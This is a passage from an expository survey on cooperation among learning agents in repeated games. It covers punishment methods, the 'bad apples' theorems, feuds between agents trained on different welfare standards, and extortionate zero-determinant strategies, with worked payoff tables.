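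They also tested APC in Coins and three larger games. In a snowdrift game, four agents all benefit when snow is cleared, but whoever clears it loses some reward. In a stag hunt, four agents can hunt hares alone or earn more by hunting stags together. In a foraging game with 12 agents, some can harvest forbidden berries, which permanently reduces the value of the ordinary ones.

APC did best in all four games, measured by the group's reward before subtracting fines and the cost of punishing. Tang and colleagues added a punishment action to several other learning methods, but most failed to learn to use it effectively. Schmid and colleagues' method, which rewards punishers, earned less than ordinary independent learners in every game except Coins. Tang and colleagues say its agents neglected the game itself to pursue the rewards for punishing.

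Two further tests help to explain APC's success.

| Group reward | Coins | Snowdrift | Stag hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full APC | 24.63 | 119.62 | 18.96 | 439.28 |
| Untrained defection network | 0.01 | 31.80 | 0.01 | 60.65 |
| Punishing every detected defection | 24.62 | 119.46 | 18.96 | 438.76 |

The agents needed to recognize defections, but adapting the probability of punishing them made almost no difference when the agents played with one another. Even agents that punished every defection they detected rarely had to by the end, because the others had learned to avoid punishment. Among these experiments, this is the clearest case of a threat that sustains cooperation while rarely being carried out.

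When opponents never changed, APC punished them less over time, while the version without the adaptive probability kept losing reward by punishing them. A falling rate of punishment can therefore mean either that the threat has worked or that the punisher has given up.

Tang and colleagues chose fines large enough to offset the likely gain from defecting. In Coins, for example, the fine was 1.1 and a stolen coin was worth 1. If the value of every coin doubled, the same fine would no longer deter theft. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* avoids this problem by basing the penalty on differences between the agents' rewards.

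In its Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector gets 0 and its victim gets −3. If the victim has averaged −3 so far, the exchange moves 3 from the defector to the victim, leaving the defector with −3 and the victim with 0. If all agents cooperate equally, they exchange nothing. As with APC, the designer builds the penalty into every agent, and a selfish agent might prefer not to take part.

### Committed defectors in large groups

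The learners in these experiments could all change their behavior, but a large group is likely to include someone who won't, whatever the others do. In *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (2020), Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that a small share of such players can make cooperation impossible in a large group. Their result covers games with anonymous players, including a Prisoner's Dilemma in which players have random partners they can't identify.

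Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022), in *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games*, extended the result to groups that can reward or punish particular players. Each player may be a "bad apple" who always takes the same action. The theorem applies if this action is population dominant, meaning that whoever takes it earns more than the group's average by at least

$$c \times \frac{\text{number of players taking another action}}{N},$$

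where $N$ is the size of the group and $c$ is a positive constant. Free-riding meets this condition in the public goods game. With one free-rider among five players, the free-rider gets 2.4 and the average is 1.6. The difference is 0.8, which equals the share of players who contribute, so $c=1$.

Rational players could earn as much as bad apples by imitating them. To prevent this, the group would have to cut everyone's reward in response to one additional free-rider. But the number of bad apples varies by chance, and in a large group one more free-rider barely changes how many the others expect to see. A threat strict enough to deter imitators would therefore often destroy cooperation even when nobody had imitated a bad apple.

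If each player has an independent 1 percent chance of being a bad apple, a group of five has a 95 percent chance of containing none. For a group of 1,000, that chance is about 1 in 23,000. As the group grows, the average reward in every Nash equilibrium approaches what the players would get if nobody contributed, however patient they are and however well they can observe one another.

Sugaya and Wolitzky also give a bound for groups of limited size, which can be applied to the public goods game. With a multiplier of 3 and a 1 percent chance that each player is a bad apple, the average payoff would be 1.98 if all the rational players contributed.

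| Players | Highest average payoff the bound allows |
|---|---|
| 100 | No limit below full cooperation |
| 1,000 | 1.24 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 |
| 100,000 | 0.13 |

The limit falls with the square root of the group's size. A footnote in the 2022 manuscript calls the underlying convergence exponential, which is too fast if bad apples occur independently. The theorem does not conflict with Schmid and colleagues' results for 128 agents, because those agents had no fixed commitment to defect and could fine one another.

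Rewarding contributors does not solve the free-rider problem if the money comes from other players. These payments only move money around the group, so a free-rider who pays nobody still earns more than average. A wealthy outsider could pay for contributions, much as Dasgupta and Musolesi's punishers received payment from the simulation. Withdrawing cooperation can also work if players meet in pairs and know whom they are facing, because they can then defect against free-riders and cooperate with everyone else.

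Compulsory fines can restore cooperation in the public goods game by pushing free-riders' payoffs below the average. In a group of 1,000 with ten free-riders, each contributor gets 1.97 and each free-rider gets 2.97. One fine of 0.7 would still leave a free-rider ahead, but two would reduce its payoff to 1.57. If the punisher also loses 0.7 per fine, fining all ten free-riders twice reduces the group's total payoff per round by 28, from 1,980 to 1,952.

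The group would have to keep bearing this cost because bad apples never reform. If it stopped fining players who didn't respond, as APC gradually does, rational players would have a reason to imitate them.

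## What if the agents disagree about what cooperation is?

Two agents that have both learned to cooperate can still end up punishing each other if they have learned different ways of cooperating. This differs from the case of a bad apple, which defects by anyone's standard.

amTFT and CCC both aim for the highest total reward and assume that all cooperative policies are interchangeable. Lerer and Peysakhovich considered total reward a natural target because their games were symmetric. For other games, they say, the designer can replace it with a different objective in the cooperative training run and leave the rest of the algorithm alone. The trouble starts when the partner's designer has chosen another objective.

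### Two standards and one feud

Suppose agents A and B can each give up 1 unit of reward to help the other. B's help is worth 5 to A, while A's help is worth only 2 to B. The table lists A's reward first.

| | B helps | B doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| **A helps** | 4, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A doesn't help** | 5, −1 | 0, 0 |

Withholding help always saves 1, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma with unequal payoffs.

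A's designer trains it to maximize the total reward, which requires both agents to help in every round and gives A 4 and B 1 per round. B's designer wants the worse-off agent to get as much as possible. By that standard, A should always help and B should help in every other round, which gives each an average of 1.5. Both arrangements are efficient, since neither agent could get more without the other getting less. Both agents also do better under either arrangement than under mutual defection, so threats could sustain either one.

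Now let both agents use amTFT with no tolerance for debit, a severity factor of 1.2 and a discount factor of 0.9. B helps in odd-numbered rounds and rests in even ones.

| Round | A | B | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | helps | helps | 4, 1 |
| 2 | helps | rests | −1, 2 |
| 3 | punishes | helps | 5, −1 |
| 4 | punishes | punishes | 0, 0 |
| 5 | helps | punishes | −1, 2 |
| 6 | punishes | rests | 0, 0 |
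| 7 | punishes | punishes | 0, 0 |
| 8 | helps | rests | −1, 2 |
| 9 | punishes | helps | 5, −1 |
| 10 | punishes | punishes | 0, 0 |

When B rests in round 2, it saves 1 compared with what A's standard requires. A computes a debit of 1 and withholds its help for two rounds. B's standard requires A to always help, so B also computes a debit of 1 and punishes A in return. Rounds 5 to 10 then repeat forever, and each agent averages 0.5. Under either standard, A would have earned at least 1.5 and B at least 1.

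Neither agent has made a mistake or misjudged a debit. A higher threshold would only delay the feud, because B adds to its debit every time it rests.

If the agents swapped standards, there would be no feud. Both would help in every round, though A's standard would require less of B, and they would earn 4 and 1. The conflict arises here because each agent's standard favors that agent.

### The loss in trained agents

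Stastny and colleagues call a game a bargaining problem if it has several efficient equilibria and the players prefer different ones. Their example is Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to attend a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. In the symmetric version, Bach gives them 3 and 2, Stravinsky gives them 2 and 3, and going to different concerts gives both 0. Tossing a coin to choose the concert gives each 2.5 on average. The coin toss is optimal under every impartial welfare function, meaning any way of scoring outcomes that ignores which player is which.

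If Bach instead gives the players 4 and 1 and Stravinsky gives them 2 each, impartial standards favor different outcomes. Bach has the higher total, and Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player. The coin toss gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, the payoffs with the highest product.

Stastny and colleagues trained agents in this asymmetric game, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, in Coins and in an asymmetric version of Coins. In asymmetric Coins, two coins appear at once. The players can collect the Cooperation coin only by stepping on it together, and one of them benefits more from it. The Disagreement coin is for one player alone. The players earn the most in total if they always take the Cooperation coin, but under an egalitarian standard the less favored player may sometimes take a Disagreement coin.

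Some of the amTFT agents learned to maximize the total reward. Others learned to maximize

$$w^{\text{IA}} = V_1 + V_2 - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\,|e_1 - e_2|,$$

where $e_i$ is player $i$'s accumulated reward, with older rewards counting less, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for inequality. The researchers then paired agents from separate training runs. A pair scored 0 if cooperation broke down and 1 if it did as well as possible by at least one of the two standards.

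In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the two asymmetric games, separately trained agents that shared a standard of cooperation did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those with different standards did much worse. In asymmetric Coins, pairs that both maximized the total scored 0.82, and pairs that both penalized inequality scored 0.95. Mixed pairs seem to have scored 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which agent had which standard. The low score may reflect a feud, since mixed pairs in the helping game also feuded in only one of the two arrangements.

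amTFT failed in different ways in the two asymmetric games. In asymmetric Coins, it punished some actions as defections even though they served the other standard of cooperation. In the concert game, a partner who goes to the other concert gains nothing by it, so amTFT detects no defection and doesn't punish. The two agents can therefore keep going to different concerts.

Designers may not get the standard they chose. In the concert game, some agents trained on the total reward learned to go to the Stravinsky concert together, and Stastny and colleagues discarded those runs. LOLA agents have no explicit welfare function, and different pairs settled on different concerts.

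Researchers have mostly studied symmetric games. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) notes that research on social dilemmas rarely addresses agents with different actions or rewards.

### Accepting more than one standard

Stastny and colleagues also gave amTFT a list of acceptable standards. Before punishing, the agent checks whether its partner is following a different standard. If so, it picks again at random from its own list. It punishes only if it detects a real defection. In the concert game, cooperation failed only when the two agents' lists shared no standard. In asymmetric Coins, pairs in which at least one agent accepted both standards scored between 0.69 and 0.95.

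A partner can exploit this flexibility by accepting only the standard it prefers. The next table shows what two designers would get in the concert game by choosing different lists. It leaves out the rounds their agents spend finding a common standard. A prefers Bach.

| | B accepts both | B accepts only Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts both** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **A accepts only Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

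Each designer does best by insisting if the other is flexible and by being flexible if the other insists, so choosing the lists is also a bargaining problem.

A better switching rule would not remove this trade-off. Suppose the policies for each standard form an equilibrium. If each agent follows the standard it prefers, A can't earn more than it would if both followed B's standard, because A would then have gained by deviating from that equilibrium. Likewise, B can't earn more than it would if both followed A's standard. An agent flexible enough to reach an efficient outcome with partners of both kinds must therefore give up being in equilibrium, which leaves it open to exploitation. Stastny and colleagues note that this holds even if the agents can communicate.

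### Threats that enforce an unfair split

Both standards in the helping game are defensible, but a threat can also enforce a split that no impartial standard would recommend. The folk theorem already allowed for unequal equilibria. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* explains that the new discovery was a class of strategies that secure the larger share for the player using them. Press and Dyson (2012) called these strategies extortionate in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*.

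The one-sided arrangement in the LOLA example, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, was a simple case. An extortioner cooperates with probability $c$ after its partner has cooperated and never after its partner has defected. If the partner cooperates in a fraction $y$ of all rounds, the extortioner cooperates in a fraction $cy$, whatever pattern the partner follows. The reward formulas from that example then become

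$$V^1 = 1 + (3-c)\,y, \qquad V^2 = 1 + (3c-1)\,y.$$

The extortioner's surplus over the mutual-defection reward of 1 is $(3-c)/(3c-1)$ times its partner's, whatever the partner does. As before, the partner earns the most by always cooperating if $c$ is greater than 1/3.

| $c$ | Ratio of surpluses | Rewards if the partner always cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | 1 | 3, 3 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 3.4, 1.8 |
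| 0.4 | 13 | 3.6, 1.2 |

With other payoffs, the extortioner may also have to take account of its own last action. Write $p_{CD}$ for its probability of cooperating after it cooperated and its partner defected, $v_{CD}$ for the fraction of rounds with that outcome, and so on. In the long run, the extortioner starts cooperating as often as it stops, so

$$(p_{CC}-1)\,v_{CC} + (p_{CD}-1)\,v_{CD} + p_{DC}\,v_{DC} + p_{DD}\,v_{DD} = 0.$$

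This is true whatever the partner does. The extortioner can choose its probabilities so that each outcome's coefficient is proportional to the extortioner's surplus in that outcome minus $\chi$ times the partner's surplus. The equation then implies that the extortioner's average surplus is $\chi$ times the partner's. Press and Dyson reach the same result using a determinant, which is why these are called zero-determinant strategies.

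For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and $\chi = 3$, dividing the differences by 26 gives one of their examples.

| Last round, extortioner first | Surpluses | Own minus 3 × partner's | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2, 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Cooperated, defected | −1, 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Defected, cooperated | 4, −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

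A partner that always cooperates earns 1.91 and the extortioner 3.73. Remembering more rounds doesn't help the partner.

### Who gives in?

A learner that only tries to raise its own reward usually gives in to an extortioner. Press and Dyson simulated partners that changed their strategy in small steps against an extortioner with $\chi = 5$. In every run, the extortioner reached its maximum of 3.94 and the partner got 1.59. They did not prove that this always happens.

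Learning agents can also discover extortion themselves. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) trained agents that take their partners' learning into account. Against naive learners, these agents found policies similar to Press and Dyson's.

Extortion works badly when both players use it. According to *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012), two extortioners who play each other both get a surplus of zero. With $c = 0.6$, for example, each would cooperate only 0.6 times as often as the other, so cooperation would die out. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) found that in all but the smallest evolving populations, the successful strategies were generous ones that forgive defections.

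The partner can also refuse to adapt. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) describes "unbending" strategies, including Pavlov, against which an extortioner does best by offering a fair split. In the game with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, an extortioner with $c = 0.6$ averages 1.92 against Pavlov, while tit-for-tat gets 3. But an extortioner that lowered its demands in small steps might never discover that a fair split gets more. Its average would fall to 1.72 at $c = 0.9$, because even rare defections after mutual cooperation eventually end that cooperation for good.

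A selfish learner gives in to an extortioner whose strategy is fixed, but a selfish extortioner should also give in to a partner that never yields. As with the lists of standards, the advantage goes to the player that commits to a strategy and leaves the other to adapt.

People often resist extortion. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students each played 60 rounds against a program, without being told what kind of opponent they faced. Students cooperated 34 percent of the time with extortionate programs and 68 percent with generous ones, although the financial incentives to cooperate were similar. The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, but the generous programs earned over 18 percent more than the extortionate ones.

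The students refused to cooperate, giving up some of their own earnings to reduce the extortioner's. This resistance may depend on who people think they are playing against. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people knew that their opponent was a computer and played for longer. They eventually cooperated about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones, and the extortionate programs earned more.

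### Choosing a standard in advance

Clifton and Riché point out that designers can agree on a welfare function before they know the environment. But they may prefer different functions, and even under a shared function, several policy pairs can be equally good.

Bargaining theory offers several welfare functions. The table applies four from Stastny and colleagues' list to the helping game, with mutual defection as the outcome if bargaining fails. A helps in every round under all four.

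| Standard | What it asks for | How often B helps | Average rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Highest total | Always | 4, 1 |
| Nash | Highest product of gains | Always | 4, 1 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Gains in proportion to the most each could get | 4 rounds in 5 | 3, 1.2 |
| Egalitarian | Highest gain for the worse-off player | 1 round in 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |

Each standard has a drawback. The utilitarian and egalitarian standards depend on the units the designers use to measure reward. If A's designer divided all of A's rewards by 4, the egalitarian standard would require B to help in every round. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky standards avoid this problem, but under the Nash standard, improving one of the available outcomes can leave a player worse off, and under Kalai–Smorodinsky, an option that nobody chooses can change the result.

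Designers who can't negotiate might rely on a focal point, an option that stands out to both of them. In the symmetric concert game, the coin toss is an obvious focal point. But in the helping game, equal rewards, equal effort and the highest total reward all stand out. Lerer and Peysakhovich left for future work the question of how an agent could identify the right focal point.

Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest that agents could communicate. This would help two people who only need to agree on which side of a corridor to use. In a bargaining problem, however, an agent may gain by lying. Suppose A and B agree to equalize their rewards in the helping game, and B claims that helping lowers its reward by 1.5 instead of 1. B would then have to help in only 46 percent of rounds. Its true average reward would rise from 1.5 to 1.54, while A's would fall to 1.31.

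Building fairness into the training reward has a similar weakness, because designers have to decide how much fairness should count. In the helping game, suppose both designers subtract $\beta$ times the difference in average rewards from the total. If $\beta$ is below 2/3, B should always help, and if it is above 2/3, B should help half the time. If A's designer chose 0.6 and B's chose 0.7, the agents would punish each other as in the first example. If the values were swapped, the agents would not feud.
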